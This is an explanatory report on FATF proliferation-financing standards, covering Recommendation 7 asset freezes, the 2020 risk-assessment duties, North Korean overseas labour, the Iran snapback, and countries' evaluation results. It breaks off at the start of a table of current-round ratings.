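The most recent report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, although the Council ordered states to send all such workers home by 2019. Nearly all are in China and Russia. They earned North Korea between 450 and 800 million dollars in 2025, and the government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Some make military drones in Russian factories, and Russia has issued student visas to disguise workers.

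These are rough estimates, and the upper figure for the workforce is nearly three times the lower one. The figure of "around 100,000" workers in The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) is the top of that range. The dollar figure covers all earnings from the programme, and North Korea spends only part of them on weapons. The MSMT draws on information from its member governments and on public sources, and it admits it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it uses. But it warned 35 countries before publication and included their replies where they offered new information.

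The Panel's members included Russian and Chinese nationals, and its reports were UN documents. This made its findings harder for Moscow and Beijing to dismiss, but it gave their experts a chance to resist awkward passages. The MSMT can accuse the Russian government of running a visa scheme without any Russian's agreement. Its drawback is that it includes only the United States and its partners, and neither of the two countries that host most of the workers. The eleven member governments say in their joint statement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), that they want the Panel back "in the same strength and structure".

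In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union cited the MSMT's findings in a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Unlike a UN listing, which binds every member state, these sanctions bind only people and firms under those governments' jurisdiction.

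The loss of the Panel also makes it harder for countries to meet the FATF's demands. In the current round of mutual evaluations, they must show that they have adequately assessed their proliferation-financing risks, including the risk from North Korea's growing financial connections. The FATF acknowledges that reliable information for this is harder to get without the Panel. The United States can turn to its intelligence agencies, but a small country with a busy port and a company registry open to foreigners may have no comparable source. It could once check the names and ships in the Panel's reports against its own records. It can still do that with the MSMT's reports, but they have appeared less often and each covers a single theme. A government wary of offending China or Russia may also be reluctant to base an official risk assessment on accusations from eleven Western-aligned states.

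## What do the proliferation-financing rules of 2012 and 2020 require?

Recommendation 7, which the FATF adopted in February 2012, requires governments to freeze the assets of anyone on certain UN sanctions lists. In October 2020, the FATF also began requiring governments to assess their proliferation-financing risks. Banks first encountered proliferation financing through an earlier Security Council resolution, which contains no sanctions list.

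The Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan publicly admitted passing on nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to ban terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to ban anyone from financing attempts to do so. States must also control the funds and services behind exports that could contribute to these weapons. But the resolution doesn't list names for banks to check their customers against, so a bank would have to work out for itself whether a payment for valves or machine tools would help a weapons programme.

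In 2006 the Council took a more practical approach. Resolutions 1718 on North Korea and 1737 on Iran ordered states to freeze the assets of named parties, and banks could screen customers for those names as they already did for listed terrorists.

The FATF started with non-binding guidance on the new resolutions in 2007. In June 2008 it published a typologies report, a study of methods based on real cases. The report described procurement networks that buy through front companies and intermediaries and pay through ordinary banks. A bank has little chance of recognising this trade on its own, because many of the goods also have civilian uses and the bank usually sees only a payment and perhaps a short description of the cargo. A status report in February 2010 proposed a broad working definition of proliferation financing and discussed policy options, including new criminal offences and wider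 powers to freeze assets.

In 2012 the FATF made only list-based sanctions binding. Recommendation 7 "is limited to the implementation of targeted financial sanctions", according to a footnote in the FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation*, and does not cover the other requirements of UN resolutions, including resolution 1540. It is still disputed whether that was too narrow.

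### Recommendation 7, clause by clause

The Recommendation is two sentences long, and most of the detail is in its interpretive note. The FATF (2012) treats the note and the definitions in its glossary as part of the standard.

The asset freeze covers parties on the Security Council's proliferation lists, currently the North Korean list and the Iranian list that snapback restored. Governments don't have to propose names of their own. They also don't have to freeze the assets of a company that appears only on an American or European list, although their own laws may require it.

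Everyone in the country, including landlords, lawyers and shipyards as well as banks, must freeze sanctioned assets without warning the owner. They must act "without delay", which the FATF defines in hours.

"Funds or other assets" covers almost every kind of property, from bank balances to ships, and the FATF explicitly added oil and other natural resources in October 2016. The rules apply without proof that a particular asset is linked to weapons, so they cover a listed official's holiday flat as well as his company's procurement account.

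The phrase **"owned or controlled directly or indirectly"** extends the freeze beyond property in the listed party's own name to property that the party owns jointly with others, holds through another company, or controls without owning. The note also includes income from such property and the assets of anyone acting on the listed party's behalf.

The FATF sets no percentage at which a company's assets count as its shareholder's, so governments or their sanctions authorities set one. The United States uses 50% or more and adds together the stakes of several listed owners. The United Kingdom uses more than 50%, with a separate test for control. If a listed party holds 30% of a company and can appoint most of its board, the United Kingdom could therefore count the company's assets as that party's under the control test, even though the stake is below the ownership threshold. These differences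 matter most for minority stakes, since a 60% stake is above the threshold in both countries.

While the freeze covers what a listed party already has, the ban on making funds available prohibits anyone else's money from reaching or benefiting that party, "directly or indirectly". If a friendly firm pays a listed company's shipping bill, it breaks the ban even though the listed company receives no cash.

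Governments must tell banks about new listings and require them to report any assets they have frozen and any attempted transactions. Governments must also supervise compliance, be able to punish failures, and protect third parties who acted in good faith.

Under resolution 1718, a state can release a listed person's frozen money for basic expenses such as food, rent, medicine, taxes and legal fees if it notifies the sanctions committee and the committee doesn't object within five working days. Extraordinary expenses need the committee's approval. A frozen account can still receive interest and payments due under contracts that predate the listing, but this money is frozen too. Governments also need a procedure for releasing the assets of people who share a name with someone on the list but are not that person.

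**Delisting.** A government cannot remove a name from a UN list by itself, but it must publish a procedure for listed parties to ask the Security Council to do so. They can apply through their government or through the Focal Point for De-listing, a UN office the Council established in 2006. The Council's committees decide by consensus, so a single Council member can keep a name on the list.

The FATF revised the interpretive note in June 2017 to match newer UN resolutions, but the basic structure has stayed the same since 2012.

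### What changed in October 2020

Recommendation 7 set out what banks had to do once they found a listed party, but it did not require them to study how such a party might reach them. *New standards against the financing of the proliferation of weapons*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, says that before the 2020 amendments countries and firms "had no specific obligations" to manage proliferation-financing risk unless their rules on money laundering or terrorist financing already covered it. At its June 2019 meeting in Fukuoka, the G20 asked the FATF to do more.

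The FATF (2020) responded by amending Recommendation 1, its general standard on risk. Countries must now identify and assess the risk that somebody will breach, fail to implement or evade the sanctions in Recommendation 7, and act to reduce it. Banks and other financial institutions must do the same for their own business, and so must "designated non-financial businesses and professions", which include lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents. In June 2021 the FATF clarified that the duty also applies to crypto firms.

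For a bank, this means looking at its customers, products and foreign connections. White & Case advised banks to document the assessment separately from those on money laundering and terrorist financing, because the risks differ. A country where terrorists raise money may have no connection with North Korean procurement, while a little-noticed shipping registry may have many. The FATF lets firms manage the risk within their existing sanctions or compliance programmes, so a separate document isn't strictly necessary, but a bank that just copies its terrorist-financing assessment is unlikely to learn much about its proliferation-financing risk.

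The FATF also amended Recommendation 2, on cooperation within a government, and added an interpretive note describing a framework for agencies to coordinate and exchange information. A customs office may know that a company is shipping controlled machine parts, an intelligence agency may know who controls the company, and a bank supervisor may know where it keeps its money. Unless they share this information, they may all fail to recognise a listed party.

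Governments can publish the results of their national assessments. The United Kingdom published its first, HM Treasury's *National risk assessment of proliferation financing*, in 2021 and called it "an initial step". *Crafting Robust Proliferation Financing National Risk Assessments*, by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, is based on 23 public assessments from 2015 to 2023. That is a small number compared with the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's network, though some governments probably keep theirs confidential.

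### A strict rule and a risk-based duty

The FATF's other preventive rules mostly let a bank do less where the risk is low, but Recommendation 7 does not. When the FATF (2020) consulted the public on the amendments, it wrote that the mandatory provisions "must still be observed regardless of the level of risk". In the final announcement, it called them "strict rule-based obligations on all natural and legal persons".

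The two duties are compatible because the strict rule governs what a firm does with a listed party's assets, and the risk-based duty governs how much effort it puts into finding them.

If a rural savings cooperative whose members are all local farmers, or a bank that finances shipping in East Asia, finds that it holds money belonging to a company on a UN list, it must freeze the whole amount, however small the balance or low the risk. The checks expected of them before such a discovery differ. The cooperative may reasonably do little more than compare its members' names with the UN lists, while the shipping bank should look into who owns its customers, what their vessels carry and whether the ships' movements match their papers.

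A government can exempt a type of business from the duty to assess this risk if it can show that the risk is low, but the business must still comply with the freeze.

A bank may make a reasonable search and still miss a listed party's assets. Those assets remain subject to the freeze, so a payment may breach the sanctions even though the bank's controls suited the known risk. Whether the bank pays a penalty depends on national law. American authorities can impose civil penalties without proving that a bank knew about the listed party, although the quality of its controls affects the amount. A cautious bank therefore has a reason to search harder than its assessed risk warrants, or to turn away customers who would be expensive to check.

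The FATF tried to limit this effect. Its 2020 announcement asked countries to apply the new duties in a way that keeps financial services open to people who have trouble getting them. In February 2025 it revised Recommendation 1 again, so that countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are lower. This should help the farmers' cooperative with its paperwork, but the bank will still fear being penalized for missing a name.

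### The guidance of 2021

The FATF published its guidance on the new duties in June 2021, after a public consultation that March. The guidance isn't binding. Its most useful contribution is to explain the three failures that the 2020 text names:

- *Breach or non-implementation* typically results from weak rules or controls. A government may pass on a new listing late, or a bank may screen its customers too rarely.
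- *Evasion* is deliberate, as with North Korea's front companies.

Faster notices and better software help against breach and non-implementation, but much less against evasion. White & Case likewise warned that screening alone was likely to be insufficient.

The guidance also has an updated list of warning signs, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20. The signs cover customers, account activity, shipping and trade finance. One typical sign is a freight forwarder listed as the final destination of the goods, since forwarders normally send cargo on to someone else. A single sign proves very little, because many innocent transactions also look unusual. The FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) includes a further annex of risk indicators.

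Supervisors are also advised to check that firms assess these risks properly, and to keep their demands proportionate so that banks don't respond by dropping whole groups of customers.

### How evaluators now test the rules

The FATF decided in 2020 to give countries time by leaving tests of the new duties to the next round of mutual evaluations, which is now under way. This round uses a methodology from 2022, last amended in December 2025, according to the FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. The regional bodies switch to this methodology only as they finish their previous rounds, so assessors will not test some countries on the 2020 duties until many years after the FATF adopted them.

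The larger change is in Immediate Outcome 11, the effectiveness rating for proliferation financing. It had four core issues for assessors to consider in the previous round, reproduced on the training page *Core Issues to be considered*, and now has six. Earlier FATF guidance shows that assessors used to examine cooperation between agencies partly under Immediate Outcome 1, which covers risk and coordination in general.

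| What assessors examine | Previous round | Current round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the country apply the UN sanctions without delay? | Outcome 11 | Outcome 11 |
| Does it find listed parties' assets and stop their transactions? | Outcome 11 | Outcome 11 |
| Do banks and other firms understand and follow the rules? | Outcome 11 | Outcome 11 |
| Do supervisors make sure that they do? | Outcome 11 | Outcome 11 |
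| Does the country understand and reduce the risk of breach, non-implementation and evasion? | Not a separate issue | Outcome 11 |
| Do its agencies cooperate against proliferation financing? | Partly under Outcome 1 | Outcome 11 |

Previously, a country could hope for a decent rating if it had a quick procedure for new listings and its banks knew the rules, even if it had never examined how a North Korean agent might use its company registry. Assessors now ask whether it has. The change is most demanding for places with many foreign-owned companies and little intelligence work. It also makes Outcome 11 a better test, because it helps assessors tell whether a country that found no listed assets has none or did not look.

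### A payment to a company with a listed owner

Suppose a factory in Poland buys steel castings from a trading company in Singapore and tells its bank to pay $180,000. The trading company is not on any sanctions list, but a North Korean entity on the UN list holds 60% of its shares. A local businesswoman holds the other 40%.

The Polish bank's software compares the names in the payment message with its lists and finds no match. The trading company isn't the bank's customer, so the bank probably has no record of its shareholders. The bank may discover them if it buys commercial ownership data or if something about the order makes an employee curious. Because the payment is in dollars, it also passes through an American correspondent bank, which runs its own screening and has the same difficulty.

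The bank in Singapore is better placed, because it had to find out who owned the trading company when it opened the account. It can still miss the listed party, because rules on customer checks focus on the people at the end of an ownership chain, and this party is an organisation in the middle of one. The bank needs to screen every company in the chain, and repeat this when the UN list or the shareholders change.

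Once a bank knows about the 60% stake, what it must do depends on its place in the chain:

- The Polish bank must refuse the payment, because the money would indirectly benefit the listed shareholder. The 180,000 dollars still belongs to the factory and would normally stay in its account.
- The American bank, if the money has reached it, must block the funds and may not send them back without a licence.
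- The Singaporean bank must freeze the trading company's account without warning. It freezes the entire balance, because the listed entity's majority stake brings all of the company's assets under the freeze, not 60% of them.

Each bank then reports to its national authority. The Singaporean bank reports the frozen balance, and the Polish bank reports the attempted payment. A bank may also have a separate duty to file a suspicious transaction report, usually with the country's financial intelligence unit. American banks must report attempts to violate or evade sanctions as suspicious activity, as White & Case explains, but not every country's law requires this.

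The businesswoman may have done nothing wrong, but her company can no longer pay its staff. The company can ask the authorities to release money for permitted expenses. She would need permission to buy out her partner, because the partner's shares are frozen too.

If the North Korean entity had put its 60% in a cousin's name before the bank checked, the freeze would still apply, because the entity would still control the company. But the registry would list two private shareholders, and list screening would flag neither. The bank would have to notice something else, such as a cousin with no visible income having paid for a majority stake.

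## Should proliferation financing be defined narrowly or broadly?

In the Polish factory example, the banks had to act because a shareholder of the trading company was on a UN list. If no listed party had been involved, Recommendation 7 would not have applied, even if the company's owners had planned to spend the factory's money on missile parts. The FATF uses this kind of narrow definition in its binding rules and a much broader one in its guidance.

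The narrow definition comes from the 2020 duty to assess risk. In its 2025 report on evasion schemes, the FATF wrote that proliferation-financing risk means "strictly and only" the potential breach, non-implementation or evasion of the sanctions in Recommendation 7.

The broad definition dates from the 2010 status report. It covers providing funds or financial services used, in whole or in part, to make, acquire, export, transport, stockpile or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also covers financing for missiles and other means of delivery, and for related materials such as dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) when the purpose is not legitimate. The FATF reworded the definition for its 2021 guidance and used the new version again in 2025. The new version adds raising and moving money, and it omits the final clause of the 2010 version, which limited the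 definition to financing that broke national laws or, where applicable, international obligations.

### One purchase under both definitions

Suppose a trader in Malaysia, who is not on any sanctions list, orders pressure transducers from a German manufacturer. These instruments measure gas pressure, and both chip factories and uranium enrichment plants use them. A customer abroad has paid the trader in advance.

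| The customer | Within the binding definition? | Within the broad definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company on the UN's North Korean list, buying for a weapons programme | Yes | Yes |
| A company with no link to any listed party, buying for a weapons programme | No | Yes |
| A company on the UN's North Korean list, buying for a civilian factory | Yes | No, unless the deal also helps a weapons programme |

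German export controls may still forbid the sale to the second customer, and resolution 1540 obliges states to control the financing of such exports. But the trader's bank could miss the purchase without lowering its country's rating on Recommendation 7.

In the third case the binding definition goes further than the broad one, because a freeze applies to a listed party whatever it is buying or selling. A real example is North Korea's trade in wigs and false eyelashes, which made up nearly 60 per cent of its exports to one neighbouring country in the first half of 2024, according to the FATF's 2025 report. UN sanctions allow foreign companies to buy these goods, but the North Korean firms that produce them are subordinate to entities on the UN list, so an importer may be paying a listed party for legal goods.

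### Certainty and consensus

A bank can look up a name on a list, but it seldom knows what a customer will do with a pressure transducer. This matters a great deal when the duty is strict and a mistake can bring a penalty. People are also more likely to disagree about a customer's purpose than about its identity. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful, so under the broad definition a bank asked to pay for enrichment equipment would have to judge Iran's intentions. The bank does not have to make that judgement when the Security Council names the parties.

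The narrow definition also keeps the FATF out of disputes over national sanctions. Hong Kong, a FATF member in its own right, rejects sanctions that other countries impose without the UN. After the United States penalised a Hong Kong company for allegedly supporting Iran's missile programme, a government spokesman said that the city fully applied the Security Council's restrictions on Iran but not other countries' unilateral sanctions, Oscar Liu reported in the South China Morning Post. The FATF repeatedly states in its 2025 report that its discussion of other sanctions does not endorse them or change what Recommendation 7 requires.

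The same report suggests that a broader binding rule would be hard to negotiate. The FATF named Russia, a suspended member, as a place where North Korean bankers work, but it called the other main location only "a neighbouring country". This is almost certainly China, since North Korea's only other neighbours are Russia and South Korea. If the FATF would not name China in a non-binding study, China is unlikely to accept a binding definition that exposes more of its companies to scrutiny.

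The worry about national sanctions applies less to the 2021 wording, which does not mention national laws. A government could adopt it without enforcing any American listings. But a bank that wants to know who is buying for a weapons programme, and finds no UN list, will often consult the American or European one.

### What a list of names misses

Darya Dolzikova and Emil Dall argued against the narrow scope in RUSI's *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, published soon after the October 2020 plenary. They welcomed the new duty to assess risk but argued that the FATF had tied it to an outdated picture of the problem. Since 2012, proliferators had learned to hide behind front companies, intermediaries and misleading documents. The Security Council had responded by banning whole activities and by restricting most trade with North Korea because the revenue could pay for weapons. A risk assessment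 that considers only asset freezes can therefore leave out how proliferators buy parts and earn money, as well as many of the Council's own prohibitions.

Resolution 1929 on Iran, from 2010, called on countries to stop Iranian banks from opening new branches if these could contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to delivery systems for nuclear weapons. Iran Watch's *The FATF Keeps Iran on Blacklist While Ignoring Proliferation Finance Threat* cites this measure in its critique of the FATF. The measure applies to unlisted banks too, so it falls outside Recommendation 7. The FATF's countermeasures against Iran now cover new branches, but they do so under Recommendation 19.

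Lists also go out of date. The sanctions committee last added a large batch of names to the North Korean list in March 2018, so the FATF exaggerated slightly when it complained in 2025 that the Council had added nobody in almost a decade. But any front company founded after March 2018 is missing from the list, so a bank has to find out for itself who controls it.

Much of what Dolzikova and Dall want is already relevant to "evasion". A government that seriously studies how listed North Koreans might evade a freeze has to look at front companies, shipping and procurement agents. The FATF says that understanding the broader risk can help countries meet the narrower duty. The gap between the narrow and broad definitions is therefore smaller for North Korea, where much of the trade probably leads back to someone listed, than for a country with no UN listings. It is also smaller for terrorists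 seeking chemical weapons, because the FATF's terrorist-financing rules already cover money given to them.

Dolzikova and Dall also feared that a low requirement would discourage countries from doing more. The United States, Namibia, Gibraltar and Latvia had all assessed their risks before the FATF required it, and some governments had looked beyond asset freezes. The evidence since then is mixed. Many FATF members still use a broader definition, according to the FATF. But nearly half of the countries that answered its questionnaire for the 2025 report did not confirm whether they had any vulnerabilities to proliferation financing, and six more said they had none. Some countries considered their exposure low, citing their distance from sanctioned states or lack of trade with them, but this is weak reassurance because North Korea works through intermediaries in third countries. The narrow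 wording probably isn't the main cause of these shortcomings, since even the narrow rule requires countries to look for vulnerabilities.

Small banks may lose the most from a narrow national assessment. A survey by RUSI and ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, found that large international banks had led the work on proliferation financing, sometimes without government guidance. Smaller banks had generally not treated it as a separate risk. They have few resources to study procurement networks, so they depend on what their government tells them.

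### Iran leaves the definition

Resolution 2231, in which the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, ended the earlier resolutions on Iran but kept financial sanctions on listed Iranian parties for up to eight years. Those sanctions lapsed in October 2023. The following February, Hong Kong's Security Bureau notified the city's estate agents in *Expiry of financial sanctions and travel ban imposed against Iran* (2024) that the UN had taken down its Iranian list.

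The FATF did not immediately update its own documents. Iran's finance minister protested in a letter on 8 January 2024, and the FATF's president then notified members of the change, according to Iran Daily's *FATF delists Iran from Recommendation 7*. The delisting applied only to that Recommendation, and Iran remained on the blacklist and subject to countermeasures.

In September 2023, the Malaysian trader's bank would have had to freeze the money if his customer had been a UN-listed Iranian company. In November, Recommendation 7 no longer required this, although the company, the instruments and the nuclear programme had not changed. Banks in countries with their own sanctions on Iran may still have had to act.

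This explains why the FATF wrote in June 2025 that Iran was outside its definition of proliferation-financing risk, and called North Korea "the sole UN-sanctioned country". Many governments had nonetheless reported Iran as a current threat, so the FATF described how Iran evaded other sanctions with the help of oil smugglers, banks, gold traders and foreign exchange houses. The FATF could warn countries about these methods, but Recommendation 7 gave its evaluators no basis for marking down a country that ignored the warning. Iran's stock of enriched uranium had meanwhile grown far beyond the limits of the 2015 deal.

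### The snapback

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025 by notifying the Security Council of Iran's "significant non-performance" of the deal. Under the procedure, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends could not stop them with a veto. The law firm HFW notes that the option was due to expire on 18 October. The United Nations (2025) recorded that the Council had adopted no such resolution by 27 September. Six earlier resolutions came back into force that evening, New York time.

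Russia and China reject this, arguing that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes, so their notification had no legal effect. In their view, resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, which ended the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. At a later Council meeting, the British representative rejected their objections and insisted that the sanctions were in force, according to a United Nations transcript.

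The FATF treats the Security Council resolutions on Iran as valid, and needed only "minor reference updates" to its texts to bring Iran back under Recommendation 7. China, a full member, could have blocked the plenary's October 2025 statement on Iran but did not. The statement does not mention the snapback or give the numbers of the resolutions it cites, which may have made it easier for China to accept.

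The disagreement seems to have continued in private. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *"فاتف": تقدم محدود في ملف إيران مع إبقائها على القائمة السوداء*, an Arabic newspaper article from February 2026, relays what appears to be Iran's account of that month's plenary. It claims that repeated references to the snapback resolutions gave some members a reason to toughen the statement, and that 28 of 39 members approved the new countermeasures while 11 supported Iran. The count is hard to reconcile with a consensus rule, so it may describe which side delegations took in the debate.

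### How FATF members have applied the restored sanctions

The United Kingdom added 62 entities and 9 individuals to its Iranian nuclear list on 29 September 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq. UK government guidance updated in May 2026 says the UK's regulations implement the restored resolutions that contain sanctions.

OpenSanctions, a database that combines many countries' sanctions lists, shows similar action elsewhere. For one Iranian entity that the UN first listed in 2007, it gives a date of 28 September 2025 for Japan and 21 October for Switzerland. A second entity appears on the French list under an EU regulation of 29 September. Both are also on Turkey's list, but without a date. Two entries are too few to show how completely a country applied the sanctions, and the database's dates may differ from when the listings took legal effect.

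The snapback should matter most in places that follow only UN lists, because their banks may have had no duty to freeze Iranian assets after October 2023. Hong Kong is one of these places. In mid-January 2026, more than three months after the snapback, its authorities were still "following up" on the Iranian sanctions "according to established procedure", although a government website already linked to the updated UN list (Security Bureau, *United Nations Security Council Sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The delay is probably because Hong Kong turns UN sanctions into local law on instructions from the Chinese foreign ministry, and China says that these sanctions do not exist.

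The FATF's next evaluations of China and Hong Kong could therefore be awkward. If a Chinese bank serves a relisted Iranian company, assessors following the FATF's methodology should count this against China. China will reply that no valid UN listing exists, and China belongs to the plenary, which has to adopt the assessors' report by consensus.

The restored system also needs a working sanctions committee. The version of the interpretive note in CFATF's *Recommendation 7* provides for countries to propose new Iranian names to the committee set up under resolution 1737. Russia and China can each block such a committee's decisions, and they have little reason to help run one whose mandate they consider void. The Iranian list could therefore stay unchanged, with no new front companies added and no easy way to remove existing names.

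Iran's case weakens the claim that the narrow definition gives legal certainty, because it does so only while the Security Council's main powers agree on which resolutions are in force. The broad definition would have kept Iran covered throughout, but governments or banks would have had to decide which Iranian purchases served a weapons programme. Such judgements are a poor basis for freezing property but a reasonable one for assessing risk, since a government can study Iranian procurement and warn its banks without freezing anything. It is probably better to keep the freeze tied to UN lists and widen the duty to assess risk.

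### The proposal for an official definition

In its June 2025 report, the FATF recommended that its members and regional bodies consider adding an official definition of proliferation financing to its glossary within five years because, it said, differences between countries undermine international cooperation. Suppose German investigators ask for the Malaysian trader's bank records. If Malaysian law treated only breaches of UN sanctions as an offence, and his customer was not on a sanctions list, Malaysian authorities might have no legal grounds to help.

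A broad definition in the glossary would not by itself extend the duty to freeze assets, because Recommendation 7 would still refer to UN sanctions. It also would not widen the duty to assess risk unless the FATF amended Recommendation 1. Members could therefore agree on broad wording for police and prosecutors without changing banks' duties. They would still have to decide whether to restore the reference to national laws, which the FATF dropped in 2021. Restoring it would let each country's own sanctions help define the term, which Hong Kong and China would presumably resist.

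The FATF also suggested a review of countries' risk assessments within three years, which could show how many already use the broad definition. It has announced little progress on the definition since. Its summary of the June 2026 plenary does not mention the definition. The British presidency runs until the end of June 2028, and its priorities are fraud, risk-based supervision and information sharing. Crypto-assets, fraud and scam compounds were prominent at the October plenary, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. If work on a definition has to wait for the next presidency, about two of the five years will remain.

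## How quickly and how well do countries freeze listed assets?

A wider definition of proliferation financing would achieve little in countries that are slow to freeze the assets the narrow rule already covers. Money can leave an account in seconds, so a UN listing is much less useful if the bank holding the money has no legal duty to freeze it until days later.

Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze assets "without delay", a time limit that FATF (2009) had already used in a paper on Special Recommendation III, the earlier rule on terrorist assets. Under the FATF's definition, which Bahrain's central bank reproduces in its rulebook (*Without delay*), the freeze should ideally come "within a matter of hours" of the decision by the Security Council or its sanctions committee. Governments should interpret the phrase in light of the need to prevent the "flight or dissipation" of the money.

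When a country identifies terrorists itself, the time for freezing their assets runs from the moment the authorities have reasonable grounds for suspicion. Only UN listings count for proliferation, so the time always runs from the UN's decision to list.

The word "ideally" leaves evaluators some discretion. They have generally accepted about 24 hours and treated a delay of several days as a defect. They can check a country's speed by comparing the dates of past changes to the UN list with the dates when each freeze became binding in the country and when supervisors told banks about it. A country that relies on ministerial orders can do well if its ministry reliably signs them within a day.

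Evaluators look for a legal duty to freeze assets, not only voluntary practice by banks. Many banks buy screening software that adds names newly listed by the UN within a day or so, whether or not their government has acted. But until the listing has force in national law, a bank that refuses its customer's instructions may be breaking its contract.

### A listing on a Friday

Suppose the Council's North Korea committee lists a trading company at 3 p.m. on a Friday in New York. The company has $2 million in a bank in each of two countries, where it is 9 p.m. UN listings take legal effect immediately in Country A, but in Country B a ministry must first publish an order.

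| Local time | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | The freeze takes effect | The law stays as it was |
| Friday, 11 p.m. | The director sends $50,000 abroad by instant payment | The director does the same |
| Saturday morning | The bank's software loads the new list and blocks the account | The bank sees the name but has no order to act on |
| Monday | The bank reports the frozen balance | The company pays a foreign supplier $1.2 million |
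| Tuesday | | The company "repays a loan" of $600,000 to the director's cousin |
| Wednesday | | The ministry publishes its order and the bank freezes the account |
| Frozen | $1,950,000 | $150,000 |

Even Country A loses some money, because its bank updates its list only overnight. But the Friday payment was illegal there, so the authorities can punish it and ask the receiving country for help. In Country B, the company broke no national law before Wednesday. The authorities may still recover the 600,000 dollars if they can show that the cousin holds it for the company, since the freeze covers property that a listed party controls indirectly. They are unlikely to recover the 1.2 million if the supplier is genuine.

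The company may also have had a warning. The Council's fifteen members see a proposed listing before they agree on it, and a friendly official in one of those governments could tell the company.

The committee added its last large batch of North Korean names on Good Friday, 30 March 2018. The European Union added them to its own list a week later, on 6 April.

### Where the delay comes from

The EU is slow because it turns UN sanctions into law by regulation for all its member states at once. Officials must draft the text, check the identifying details, have everything translated into the EU's official languages and publish it in the Official Journal. A bank in Madrid or Vienna that relies on the EU regulation has no duty to freeze assets until the regulation is published. After the UN Security Council named more North Korean parties in resolution 2087 on 22 January 2013, the EU took until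 18 February to do the same.

Evaluators repeatedly criticised this delay in their reports on EU members during the previous round. Those governments had a partial defence, because the EU had sometimes sanctioned the same party before the UN did, so the party could not move its money in the meantime. This defence doesn't apply to a company the EU has not already listed. The EU can also move faster. In March 2016, it added the names in resolution 2270 within two days.

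An EU country can use a temporary national rule to cover the delay between a UN listing and the EU's own. While it was still in the EU, the United Kingdom passed the Policing and Crime Act 2017, under which a UN listing could take effect immediately for up to 30 days while the EU updated its list. France adopted its own temporary rule in 2020. Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has applied the UN's North Korean list automatically.

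Countries have respectable reasons for keeping a domestic step. Many legal systems don't let a government punish people for breaking a rule it hasn't published. A domestic decision also gives the listed person something to challenge in court. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled an asset freeze against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's terrorism list, partly because he had had no proper chance to contest it. But a government can allow the challenge after the freeze, and advance notice would give the person time to move the assets.

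Some countries have instead used criminal procedure, in which a prosecutor or judge orders each freeze. This is poorly suited to UN sanctions because a judge in a criminal case weighs evidence, whereas the Security Council has already decided whose assets must be frozen and states are obliged to comply.

The return of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 was an unusually easy test of speed because governments had thirty days' notice. The United Kingdom and the EU acted within two days, while Switzerland seems to have taken more than three weeks. Hong Kong's much longer delay probably had a political cause that faster procedures would not fix.

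### Results up to April 2025

The FATF's 2025 report on evasion schemes summarizes the previous round of evaluations. Of 194 countries assessed, only 26 (13%) were fully compliant with Recommendation 7. Another 79 were largely compliant, meaning that their laws had only minor shortcomings, and 89 (46%) were partially compliant or non-compliant.

The results for effectiveness were much worse. Only 16% of countries were rated high or substantial on Immediate Outcome 11. The share was 45% among FATF members and 10% among countries that belong only to a regional body.

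| | FATF members | Members of regional bodies only | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries assessed | 38 | 156 | 194 |
| Compliant or largely compliant with Recommendation 7 | 27 | 78 | 105 |
| High or substantial on Outcome 11 | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| Low on Outcome 11 | 5 | 97 | 102 |

Half of the countries outside the FATF had adequate laws, but fewer than one in ten could show those laws worked well. More than half of all countries received the lowest rating, meaning they achieved the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all. Seventeen of these belong to GIABA, the West African regional body, and only one to EAG, the Eurasian body.

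Part of the gap between law and practice comes from how the FATF updates its ratings. In the previous round, a country that passed a better law could get a higher rating on Recommendation 7 in a follow-up report, but its effectiveness rating generally stayed as it was after the assessors' visit. Some of the 105 countries with adequate laws therefore have effectiveness ratings that predate those laws. The share that would do well if assessors visited all of them today is probably higher than 16%, though nobody knows by how much.

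### What a rating can tell

The amount a country has frozen is rarely a good measure of how well it freezes proliferation-related assets, because the UN's North Korean list has only about 150 names and few countries hold any assets belonging to them. Even a country that has looked carefully and found nothing may have missed money held by a nominee.

Assessors therefore rely heavily on indirect evidence. They ask banks and company-formation agents to explain their duties, read inspection reports, and look at how firms handled false matches, where a customer's name merely resembles a listed one. A bank that investigated twenty false matches properly would probably have caught a real match under the listed name, but this shows little about whether it would catch a front company.

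FATF (2025) used the 16% figure to warn that financiers of weapons programmes would go on exploiting weak controls. The warning is reasonable, but the figure doesn't mean that North Korean money passes through the other 84% of countries, many of which it may never have reached. A high rating also doesn't measure how much money a country has kept from a weapons programme.

Ratings are also hard to compare between countries because assessors consider each country's risks. A port city with thousands of foreign-owned companies needs stronger controls than a landlocked farming country to earn the same rating.

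### The current round

The FATF (2026) had published ratings for seven countries under the new methodology by late May 2026. FATF's *Canada* gives the results for an eighth, whose report came out on 29 September.

| Country | Recommendation 7 | Outcome 11 |
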